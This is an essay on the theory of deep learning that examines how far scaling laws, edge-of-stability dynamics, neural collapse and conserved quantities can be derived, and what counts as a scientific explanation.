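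A few days after his review, Chan partly changed his mind in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. He had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but he learned from further reading that Yang had built on earlier work, including studies at Google Brain of how signals pass through untrained networks. He now credited this tradition with cumulative progress and predictions confirmed in practice, and said he would recommend it to mathematically minded newcomers. He still thought it far from established that a theory would explain why large networks generalise or which features they learn. When a reader objected that μP only keeps the sizes of a network's internal signals stable and seemed unlikely to lead to deep understanding relevant to safety, Chan agreed that μP by itself has little to do with safety.

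## How far can scaling laws be trusted without a theory behind them?

μP helps engineers copy a learning rate from a small network to a large one, but it doesn't tell them how large the network should be or how much text to train it on. For that they use scaling laws, which researchers fit to the losses of smaller networks. Marin's forecast, which came within 0.2% of the final loss, shows how accurate such a fit can be. But the best-known scaling law of 2020 led developers to train language models that were much too large for their training text, and researchers didn't work out the reasons until 2024.

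### A formula with three terms

The most widely used formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the losses they have measured.

E is the floor. Even an ideal predictor can't know exactly which word a writer will choose next, so E should equal the inherent unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. With one published set of constants, a network with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens should reach

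L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.530

Doubling the parameters would shrink the middle term by 21% and lower the loss to about 2.45. Even infinitely many parameters would only lower it to 2.17, because the shortage of text would remain.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes the network 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. The larger network lowers the parameter term by about α%, and the smaller amount of text raises the data term by about β%. At the best split the two changes cancel, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. It follows that the best number of parameters grows with the compute C as

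N ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β)

If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and the developer should increase the parameters and the text by the same factor.

### Why two laws gave different advice

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had fitted simpler power laws to networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When text was plentiful, the loss fell with the number of parameters N as N^(−0.076), so doubling N cut the loss by about 5%. When text was scarce, the loss fell with the amount of text D as D^(−0.095). The trend in N held across six orders of magnitude, and the network's shape made little difference. These formulas predict that the loss keeps falling toward zero. The paper noted that the loss must flatten out before then, but found no sign of this in its data.

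Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters for a language model grows as compute to the power 0.73. By that estimate, a developer with a thousand times more compute should use about 155 times as many parameters but only 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 networks and put the exponent at about 0.5, which implies about 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as much text.

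Hoffmann and colleagues tested their scaling law by training Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier network, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The researchers had used the law to choose its size before training it, so the result confirmed a new prediction about an expensive network.

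It was less clear why the two laws differed. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, however short. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this explanation along with several others. They reproduced the earlier setup and then corrected one feature after another. On one of their two datasets, the results were:

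| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.835 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small networks | 0.602 |
| Matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the batch size and optimiser for each network size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

(Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88, and reached 0.73 by correcting for their batch size afterwards.)

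The last layer turns a network's internal values into a probability for each token. Leaving it out underestimates the compute by about 10% for the larger networks but by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every network, which for some of the small ones was longer than the ideal training run. This is another example of Duhem's problem, since Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the schedule, which made little difference.

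Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, took a different approach. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula was right and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen. The 2020 study left out the embedding parameters. In Hoffmann and colleagues' networks, the total number of parameters is roughly

N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N now leaves out the embeddings. At about 10 million parameters the embeddings make up half the total, while in a very large network they hardly matter. When Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of this N, the best size was no longer a power of the compute. But a power law fitted over the 2020 study's range of sizes gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to 0.73.

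Porian and colleagues found that miscounting explained less than half of the gap in their experiments, so Pearce and Song may overstate its importance. Pearce and Song's calculation is still a useful warning that what looks like a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales can be a short piece of a curve, and that a close fit doesn't show where the curve will bend.

### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

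Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *a* in three ways. Two gave about 0.50, but fitting the three-term formula directly gave 0.46. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They traced the difference to the original fitting program, which had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. Hoffmann's team had also reported a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455, but an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

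The two sets of constants give these predictions for the loss:

| Parameters and training tokens | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 1 trillion and 20 trillion | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Unlimited (the floor, E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

These figures use the original, unrounded constants. The rounded constants in the body of the paper give a prediction of 1.94 for Chinchilla.

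The two fits agree in the first row, which is well within the range of the data. For a network with a trillion parameters, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.79, which is below 1.82, the lowest loss possible according to the refit. Even the gap of 0.05 for Chinchilla is large, because the loss falls so slowly at this scale that, according to the refit, reaching 1.92 would take about ten times Chinchilla's compute.

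The original constants also implied that a network of Chinchilla's scale should have about 70 training tokens per parameter. The refit gives about 20, which matches Chinchilla's actual ratio and the results of the other two methods. The advice to increase parameters and text together has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original analysis in several ways and concluded that the guidance was robust. A developer can therefore rely more on the recommended split between parameters and text than on the exact value of the floor.

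Better fitting would not remove all of this uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the standard way to four published collections of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and compared the curves up to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the highest and lowest curves.

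Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard fits left a mismatch with the data that was between 2% and 180% above the minimum possible. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei also constructed an artificial dataset on which two fits, both within 1% of the minimum, still differed 75-fold in compute. They recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from near-best fits, and provide an algorithm guaranteed to cover that range.

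The range still depends on the formula being right. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival that couples the parameter and data terms. On one large set of runs, the two formulas explained 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation. For networks larger than those used in the fit, the rival's error was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. But for the runs furthest from those used in the fit, the two were about equally accurate, and in another version of the comparison the Chinchilla formula did better on those runs. An excellent fit to the available runs was therefore not enough to show which formula to use for extrapolation.

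Marin's forecast is consistent with all of this. We can't estimate how often such forecasts fail from one success, and that success gives little reason to trust the same curve after a change in the data, the architecture or the optimiser.

### Where the exponents might come from

If theorists could derive the exponents, they would know what a trend depends on and what would change it. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations based on very different assumptions.

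One is based on the dimension of the data, the number of independent ways in which the relevant features of an example can vary. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that a network divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and approximates the correct answer by a flat piece in each. Covering a d-dimensional space with cells of width s takes about s^(−d) cells. If the number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters N, then s is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece on a smooth curve grows as s², so the squared error grows as s⁴, and

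loss − floor ∝ N^(−4/d)

For example, if d is 8, halving the width of the cells takes 256 times as many parameters and divides the avoidable loss by 16. The theory also explains why scaling laws keep holding as networks grow. If d is 50, halving the width takes about 10¹⁵ times as many parameters, so a developer could enlarge the network enormously without running out of detail to learn.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled. They estimated the dimension d from the distances between neighbouring examples in a trained network's last hidden layer, and the measured exponents were close to 4/d. Because they estimated d independently of the exponents, the formula could have failed this test.

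The theory did less well on language. The measured exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. They had allowed for this, because the loss can fall faster than 4/d implies if the function being learned has a simple structure. But that means the theory gives only a lower limit on how fast the loss falls, which isn't much help in planning a training run. A dimension of 90 implies that ten times the parameters will reduce the loss by at least 10%, and the measured reduction was 16%.

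Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from separate skills instead of a smooth space. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises their three assumptions:

- What a network learns consists of discrete pieces, called quanta.
- The network learns the most useful pieces first.
- The frequency with which the pieces are needed falls as a power law down the list.

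Suppose that the text needs the k-th skill with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−α), and that each missing skill costs the same amount whenever it is needed. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an avoidable loss of

Σ k^(−1−α), summed over k > n

which is proportional to n^(−α). If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law in N with the same exponent.

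Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on toy datasets. For a language model, they used the gradients on different tokens to sort its behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched the scaling exponent. But the exponent was already known, and the analysis required a trained network. Predicting an exponent in advance would require listing the skills and their frequencies without a trained network, and nobody has a method for doing this.

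Kernel theory leads to a similar sum, because a linearised network first learns the components of the target with the largest eigenvalues. If the sizes of the remaining components fall as a power law, so does the loss. Theorists can calculate the exponent of that power law from the kernel and the target before training, but networks that learn features can have a different exponent.

A fourth explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If the loss comes mainly from this overlap, it should fall in proportion to 1/m as the network gets wider, even if the data contain no power law. Cagnetta and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yizhou Liu and colleagues showing that superposition can produce power-law scaling this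 way. They also cite a 2026 paper by Maissam Barkeshli and colleagues, which found power laws in networks trained on random walks, which have no obvious power-law structure.

Many different mechanisms produce power laws, so observing a power law is weak evidence for any particular mechanism. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still called the reason for the power law unclear, and proposed splitting the loss into components to find out which ones shrink with scale.

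The best example of predicting an exponent for real language is still the one Cagnetta and colleagues calculated from two measured properties of the text, β and γ. They predict 0.185 ± 0.013 for TinyStories and 0.141 ± 0.025 for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia range implies that ten times as much text should remove about 23% to 32% of the avoidable loss.

A more detailed test of the theory is to plot the loss against the amount of training text separately for each number n of preceding tokens that the network can see. The theory implies that these curves all have the same shape, so they should lie on top of each other once the amount of text is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. In the experiments, they nearly did. A theory is much less likely to get a whole family of curves right by luck than a single slope.

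The theory can also suggest where a trend might change. In the Wikipedia text, the links between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at a different rate beyond that. Cagnetta and colleagues used the short-distance rate because their networks could not yet use longer links. If the theory is right, the exponent should change once networks are trained on enough text to use those links.

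However, the theory covers only the data term of the Chinchilla formula, so a laboratory still has to fit the exponent for parameters.

### From loss to abilities

Developers care about the loss mainly because they want a network that can do useful things, but a network's abilities are harder to forecast than its loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what developers can learn about large runs from small ones, describes how some abilities appear suddenly as networks grow, some get worse, and some get worse before they get better. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to the sudden ones in 2022, calling them "emergent abilities". If such jumps are real, tests on small networks may give no warning of what a large one can do.

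Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score a test can create the jump. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens, and the network gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test counts only completely correct answers, the score is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
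| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The network improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. A researcher who measured p would have expected the improvement.

This explains some jumps well and helps developers forecast them better. The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a working password or a correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct tokens out of ten. The forecast is also sensitive to small errors in p, since a network with p = 0.97 instead of 0.95 would get 74% of the answers right instead of 60%. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, later studies found that better scoring reduces the irregularity but doesn't eliminate it.

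Michaud and colleagues' theory of separate skills could also explain sudden changes. If a task depends on one skill, performance may jump when the network learns it. The average loss still falls smoothly because it reflects a very large number of skills learned at different times. The jump would then be a real change in the network, and it would remain whichever score was used.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested forecasts of abilities by reanalysing existing data on how test performance changes with the loss. After a standard transformation, a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Some of the other 61% might be predictable with a different curve, but a developer would need to know which curve to use before training the large network.

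One response is to replace the formula with a trained network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to forecast other networks' test scores from their earlier scores and their losses on individual tokens. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of networks and tasks not seen in training. An average error of 2% is useful for many purposes, but the error can be much larger on the one task a developer is worried about. It is also harder to tell when a trained network's forecast should fail than when a formula's should.

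Forecasts of a network's abilities are more reliable when they start from its loss instead of its number of parameters or the amount of text it was trained on. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a 2025 study by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that networks with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size, architecture, hyperparameters or the way they split text into tokens. This held only when the training data stayed the same. Two networks trained on different text can have the same loss and be good at different things. A laboratory that adds more computer code to its next training run therefore can't assume that the old relationship between loss and test scores will hold.

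### A trend measured over time

Some forecasters ignore the loss and plot abilities against date. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Unlike the loss on one laboratory's text, time horizons can be compared between systems from different developers.

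The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on which years the fit includes. It doubled every 207 days in the data from METR's 2025 paper, which run from 2019 to 2025. The doubling time is 89 days for the data since 2024 in the January 2026 table in *Time Horizon 1.1*. Over two years, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 58 hours (a week and a half of full-time work) at the slower rate and about 1,470 hours (most of a working year) at the faster one.

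The longer series has more data and covers a wider range of systems. The recent series would be the better guide if a lasting change in training methods caused the acceleration, but a temporary burst of investment could have produced the same acceleration. Both forecasts use the date as a stand-in for compute, money, data and new methods, which may grow at different rates in future. Choosing between the forecasts requires knowing how much each of these factors contributes to the time horizon, and no current theory of training provides that.

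## Can a regularity found by experiment later be derived?

Boyle published his gas law about two centuries before most physicists accepted a derivation of it. Theorists still can't derive the exponents of scaling laws for realistic neural networks, but they have derived a few other regularities within a few years of the first measurements. Simon and colleagues call this working "top-down", from an observation to its explanation, instead of building up from solvable cases. The most complete example concerns the curvature of the loss during training.

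### A plateau at 2/η

Curvature is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters move in some direction. It is high across a narrow valley and low along the valley floor.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness, or largest curvature of the training loss, during full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stayed at that value or slightly above it. They named the rise progressive sharpening and the plateau the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to climb from its plateau at 200 to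 a new one at 300.

They found the same pattern in eleven networks of different designs, each with two kinds of loss, and in a small language model. Others had come close to this result. Wu and colleagues noticed in 2018 that the final sharpness was about 2/η, and Jastrzębski and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that sharpness rises until it reaches a limit set by the training method. Neither group tracked the sharpness through full-batch training.

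The limit 2/η comes from the training run with a single parameter, where each step on a parabola with curvature λ multiplies the parameter by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.02, the limit is a curvature of 100. At a curvature of 90, the factor is −0.8, so the parameter crosses the minimum at each step but lands closer to it, and after ten steps it is at 11% of its starting distance. At a curvature of 110, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the parameter is about six times as far from the minimum as when it started.

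A network has many parameters, but near any point its loss is approximately quadratic. Gradient descent on a quadratic function splits into independent directions, each of which behaves like the one-parameter run. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, therefore determines whether training is stable. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) reports a run with η = 0.02 in which the sharpness reached 100 after about 2,200 steps and stayed there.

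This explains why something should happen at a curvature of 2/η, but it wrongly predicts what happens next. It predicts that at a curvature of 110, the distance will grow about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. In the experiments, the loss rose for short periods but kept falling in the long run.

Choosing a learning rate low enough to avoid the problem is rarely practical. For VGG-19, a standard image network, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues calculated that the sharpness would rise from about 6 to 2,228 if the steps were extremely small. Staying below the limit would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

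### Why training doesn't diverge

The parabola has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of a network's loss changes as the parameters move. Damian and colleagues showed that this change keeps training from diverging. Suppose the parameters are a distance x up the side of a valley with sharpness S. The loss there is about ½Sx² higher than on the valley floor. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving towards the floor, which it overshoots, or by moving along the valley to where S is smaller. The push along the valley is proportional to x², so it is negligible for small oscillations and strong for large ones.

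Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In a simplified form, the dynamics are

x(t+1) = −(1 + ηy)x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how strongly ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how steeply the sharpness varies with the parameters. While x is small, training raises the sharpness. Once y is positive, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall, and after it drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink and the cycle begins again. With a change of variables, the equations for x and y become the ones biologists use for populations of predators and prey.

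Damian and colleagues proved a more general version, which implies that gradient descent stays close to the path it would take if it reduced the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The theorem covers a limited number of steps and assumes that training keeps pushing the sharpness up, that the curvature has reached 2/η in only one direction, and that the higher derivatives of the loss are well behaved. They checked several of these assumptions numerically. Their predictions of the loss and sharpness closely followed real training for a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. With logistic loss, the condition on the higher derivatives often failed, and they needed a modified formula.

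In most runs, several directions eventually reach the limit and the oscillations interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, dealt with this by predicting only the average path. The displacement x averages to zero over the oscillations, but x² doesn't, so the push towards lower sharpness remains. If w stands for the averaged parameters and σ² for the average of x², the path with one oscillating direction is

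dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

To find σ², they required the sharpness to stay at 2/η, which gives σ² = 2α/β, the same value at which the two forces balance in the earlier equations. That requirement came from experiment, so the central flow, as they call this path, assumes the plateau. The self-stabilisation argument explains why the sharpness stays at 2/η.

They tested the full version, which allows any number of oscillating directions, on six architectures. The image networks were trained on a subset of CIFAR-10 and the others on a sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to the real parameters throughout training, while the path that ignores oscillations drifted far away. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations in each direction, even where the oscillations looked erratic.

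The fit was worse at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt changes of slope, such as those using ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero). It was usually better for squared error than for cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that developers use for language models. Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe their derivation as non-rigorous and don't have a formula to predict when it will fail.

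Theorists have since reached the same equation by other routes. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) starts from a function of two successive parameter settings, w and w′:

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

The points where this function is flat correspond exactly to the settings where training stands still and the pairs of settings it alternates between forever. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derived the central flow from this function and extended it to momentum methods, including Adam, which the 2024 version didn't cover. Momentum methods carry part of each step over into the next.

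Two other descriptions, *Rod Flow* (2026) and *Edge Flow* (2026), follow the size of the oscillations over time instead of averaging it away. *Edge Flow* reproduces the sharpness's initial overshoot of 2/η and, in part, its tendency to settle somewhat above 2/η once several directions have reached that limit.

### What these derivations leave out

All of this assumes that sharpness rises, which nobody has derived for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues cite proofs for deep linear networks, but the proofs for nonlinear networks are still narrow. For a very small classifier, *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpness rises past 2/η if the learning rate η is at least 0.9 and a certain combination of the starting values lies within 1/8 of a specified number. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that sharpness rises only if the level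 at which it would stabilise is higher than its starting level and the learning rate leaves room for it to grow. To forecast a rise this way, a theorist would have to know the stabilising level before training.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks. The effect of width agrees with kernel theory, in which the curvature of an infinitely wide lazy network doesn't change. But networks don't learn features in that limit, so the theory can't explain the large rise in curvature in VGG-19.

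Unlike these experiments, practical training uses a small batch of examples at each step. The ordinary sharpness then settles below 2/η or doesn't settle at all. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) measured a different quantity, which they called "batch sharpness". They took the curvature of each batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, then averaged over batches, giving more weight to those with large gradients. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for a range of batch sizes, learning rates and architectures.

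A quantity can settle at 2/η without controlling anything, though. Andreyev and Beneventano show that even on a simple parabola with noisy data, another ratio sits at 2/η at any learning rate, because the noise keeps the parameter moving. To tell the two cases apart, they suddenly raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size. The loss shot up only if the batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. They also proved that the oscillations are unstable above this level. However, the batch sharpness doesn't determine the ordinary sharpness, which depends on the batch size and on the course of the run. Cohen, Damian and colleagues say it isn't clear that training with small batches has a central flow.

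The connection with generalisation is weaker still. Damian and colleagues found that full-batch training generalised better at high learning rates in one standard setting, and many researchers think small-batch training generalises well because it leads to lower sharpness. But Cohen, Kaur and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their measure of sharpness is related to generalisation. The theory predicts that halving the learning rate will double the sharpness at the plateau, but it does not predict whether the network will classify more new photographs correctly.

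### Neural collapse

Simon and colleagues describe three other regularities that theorists have derived at least in part. The first appears in the last hidden layer of a classifier, which turns each image into a list of numbers, or a point in space. Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that, by the end of training, the points for each class gather tightly around their average. The class averages are all equally far from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four.

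This arrangement keeps the classes as far apart as possible. Suppose an arrow of length 1 points from the centre towards each of C class averages. The squared length of the sum of these arrows can't be negative, so the average cosine of the angle between two different arrows is at least −1/(C − 1). In the regular arrangement, every pair has exactly this cosine. For ten classes it is −1/9, which corresponds to an angle of about 96 degrees.

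In 2021, Zhu and colleagues explained neural collapse as the arrangement with the lowest loss when training uses cross-entropy and a little weight decay. Cross-entropy rewards clear separation between the classes, and weight decay prevents the network from achieving it just by making every number larger. This explains where training should end, but not how the earlier layers bring the points into that arrangement. Experiments show that the classes separate gradually from layer to layer, often at a regular rate. A model from 2025 reproduces the general pattern of this separation, but it was built to fit the phenomenon rather than derived from the update rule.

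The argument also doesn't require the labels to be correct. It should apply to a network that has memorised random labels, so neural collapse on the training images can't by itself explain good performance on new ones.

### Quantities that training conserves

In the smallest deep linear network, with output w₂w₁x, w₁² and w₂² change at the same rate if the training steps are infinitely small, so w₁² − w₂² stays constant. Theorists found the equivalent for larger linear networks, where the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant for two neighbouring layers (ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped).

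Theorists traced this to a symmetry, though it had first looked like a peculiarity of linear networks. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so the loss has no slope in that direction and gradient descent does not move that way. Physicists call the general principle Noether's theorem, which connects each continuous symmetry of a system to a quantity that stays constant.

Once they had the principle, theorists could look for symmetries in nonlinear networks and derive what training should conserve. For a hidden ReLU unit, scaling the incoming parameters up and the outgoing ones down by the same factor doesn't change the output, so the difference between their sums of squares stays constant during training. Simon and colleagues list other examples, including one for the attention layers of language models.

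These laws are exact only for infinitely small steps. In the two-parameter network, each training step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²e², where η is the learning rate and e is the current error, s − w₁w₂. When η is 0.1 and e is 1, a step shrinks the difference by 1%. The laws should be least reliable at the edge of stability, where the steps are too large for the continuous approximation. They also leave a lot undetermined, because a network with one conserved number per hidden unit can still end up with very different features.

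### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first layer of a trained network comes to reflect what the whole network is sensitive to. If f(x) is the output and W₁ the first layer's matrix, then after training, approximately,

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

The left side shows which combinations of inputs the first layer amplifies. The right side shows which changes to the input affect the output most, averaged over the data. An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution. This one is inexact, but it often predicts the most important directions in the first layer very well.

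The two sides are bound to be somewhat similar, because every input passes through W₁ before reaching the rest of the network. By the chain rule, the right side equals W₁ᵀMW₁, where M describes how sensitive the output is to the hidden units. The two sides match perfectly if M treats all hidden units alike, but it isn't obvious why training should bring a network close enough to this condition for the formula to work.

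The conservation law gives a partial answer for a two-layer linear network. If the parameters start close to zero, the conserved difference is also close to zero, so W₂ᵀW₂ is nearly equal to W₁W₁ᵀ. In this network M is W₂ᵀW₂, so the right side becomes approximately (W₁ᵀW₁)². Squaring W₁ᵀW₁ keeps its main directions but exaggerates the differences in their strength, so a direction three times as strong as another on the left is nine times as strong on the right. The ansatz therefore holds for the directions but not for their relative strengths. For nonlinear networks, Simon and colleagues report only partial explanations.

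### What made derivation possible

| Regularity | Basis of the derivation | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness settles near 2/η | How the loss curves near the current parameters | Why sharpness rises |
| Neural collapse | The arrangement with the lowest loss | How the earlier layers produce it |
| Conserved quantities | Symmetries of the architecture | What they imply for the features learned |
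| Neural feature ansatz | Partial explanations only | Why it works in nonlinear networks |

All four regularities concern summaries of a network that researchers can calculate at any point in training. Testing them also takes little compute, since even a small network trained on 5,000 photographs shows the edge of stability. But researchers can measure scaling exponents too, and that hasn't been enough to derive them.

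A more important difference may be how much the derivation depends on the data. Cohen, Damian and colleagues never use the fact that the loss comes from a neural network. The conservation laws depend only on the architecture, and the argument for neural collapse uses little more than the number of classes. Most of the open questions are ones where the content of the data should matter, such as how far the sharpness rises or which inputs a network becomes sensitive to. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and theorists may have chosen them because they looked easy to explain. Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of networks don't follow any simple law, or don't appear to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

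The plateau and neural collapse were both known before anyone derived them, so those derivations are retrodictions. Some of the theories have also made new predictions. The parabola calculation gives a different sharpness limit for each of the two common forms of momentum. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum setting of 0.9, the limits are 380 and about 136, compared with 200 without momentum. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with various amounts of momentum, the sharpness levelled off at the calculated limits. The central flow's predictions for the size of the oscillations are a harder test, because the theory has no adjustable constant to make them fit. The symmetry argument produced conserved quantities that nobody had found by measurement.

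A researcher can calculate 2/η before training starts, but has to follow the central flow step by step from the same starting parameters, repeatedly measuring the largest curvatures and how they change. This takes so much computation that Cohen, Damian and colleagues could do it only for small networks.

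## Does a regularity explain anything, and must an explanation be a deduction?

Theorists can derive the level at which sharpness settles during training, but not the exponents of most scaling laws. To say that they have therefore explained the first and only described the second is to assume that an explanation must be a deduction. That idea dominated the philosophy of science in the mid-twentieth century, but few people defend it today.

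### Explanation as derivation

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out the best-known version of the view that an explanation must be a deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces the modern discussion back to their account. In their deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "to do with laws"), a scientist explains a fact by deducing it from general laws together with statements about the particular case. All the premises must be true, and the deduction must depend on at least one of the laws.

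*Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an oar that looks bent in the water. Snell's law describes how light changes direction when it passes from water into air. From this law and the positions of the oar and the observer, it follows that the oar will look bent. Physicists can also derive Snell's law from Maxwell's equations, the basic equations of electricity and magnetism, so they can explain the law as well as the oar's appearance.

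Hempel thought explanation and prediction differed mainly in timing, because someone who made the same deduction before looking at the oar would have predicted what it looked like. He didn't claim to cover every use of the word "explain", and in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* he excludes explaining how to bake a Sacher torte. He also allowed a statistical version of explanation, in which the laws make the fact very probable instead of certain.

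The standard counterexample is a flagpole. Suppose it is 10 metres tall and the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, we can deduce that the shadow is about 17.3 metres long, and the pole's height helps explain that length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the Sun's angle. This deduction uses the same law and has true premises, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. The Chinchilla scaling law also allows deductions in both directions. From a loss of 2.530 and 20 billion training tokens, we can calculate that a network has 1 billion parameters, but it has that many because a developer chose that number.

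A deduction can also fail to explain its conclusion because a premise is irrelevant. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so if John takes them, it follows that he won't become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. Similarly, gradient descent on a parabola diverges if the learning rate times the curvature is above 2 and the run starts on a Tuesday. That statement is general and true, but the day of the week has nothing to do with the divergence.

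So a deduction can fail to explain. It is harder to say whether an explanation must be a deduction. "Someone threw a rock at it" seems to explain why a window broke, even if nobody present knows any laws about glass. Hempel could reply that this is a sketch of a deduction that a physicist could complete. That may be true, but people find the sketch explanatory without knowing whether anyone could complete it.

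### Is a scaling law a law?

Hempel's model depends on distinguishing laws from statements that merely happen to be true. There is probably no solid gold sphere a kilometre across in the universe, and no such sphere of uranium-235 either. The gold statement is true by accident, since nothing prevents such a sphere from existing. The uranium statement reflects a law, because a sphere of uranium-235 starts a runaway chain reaction at only about 17 centimetres across. We can use the uranium statement, but not the gold one, to work out what would happen if someone tried to build the sphere.

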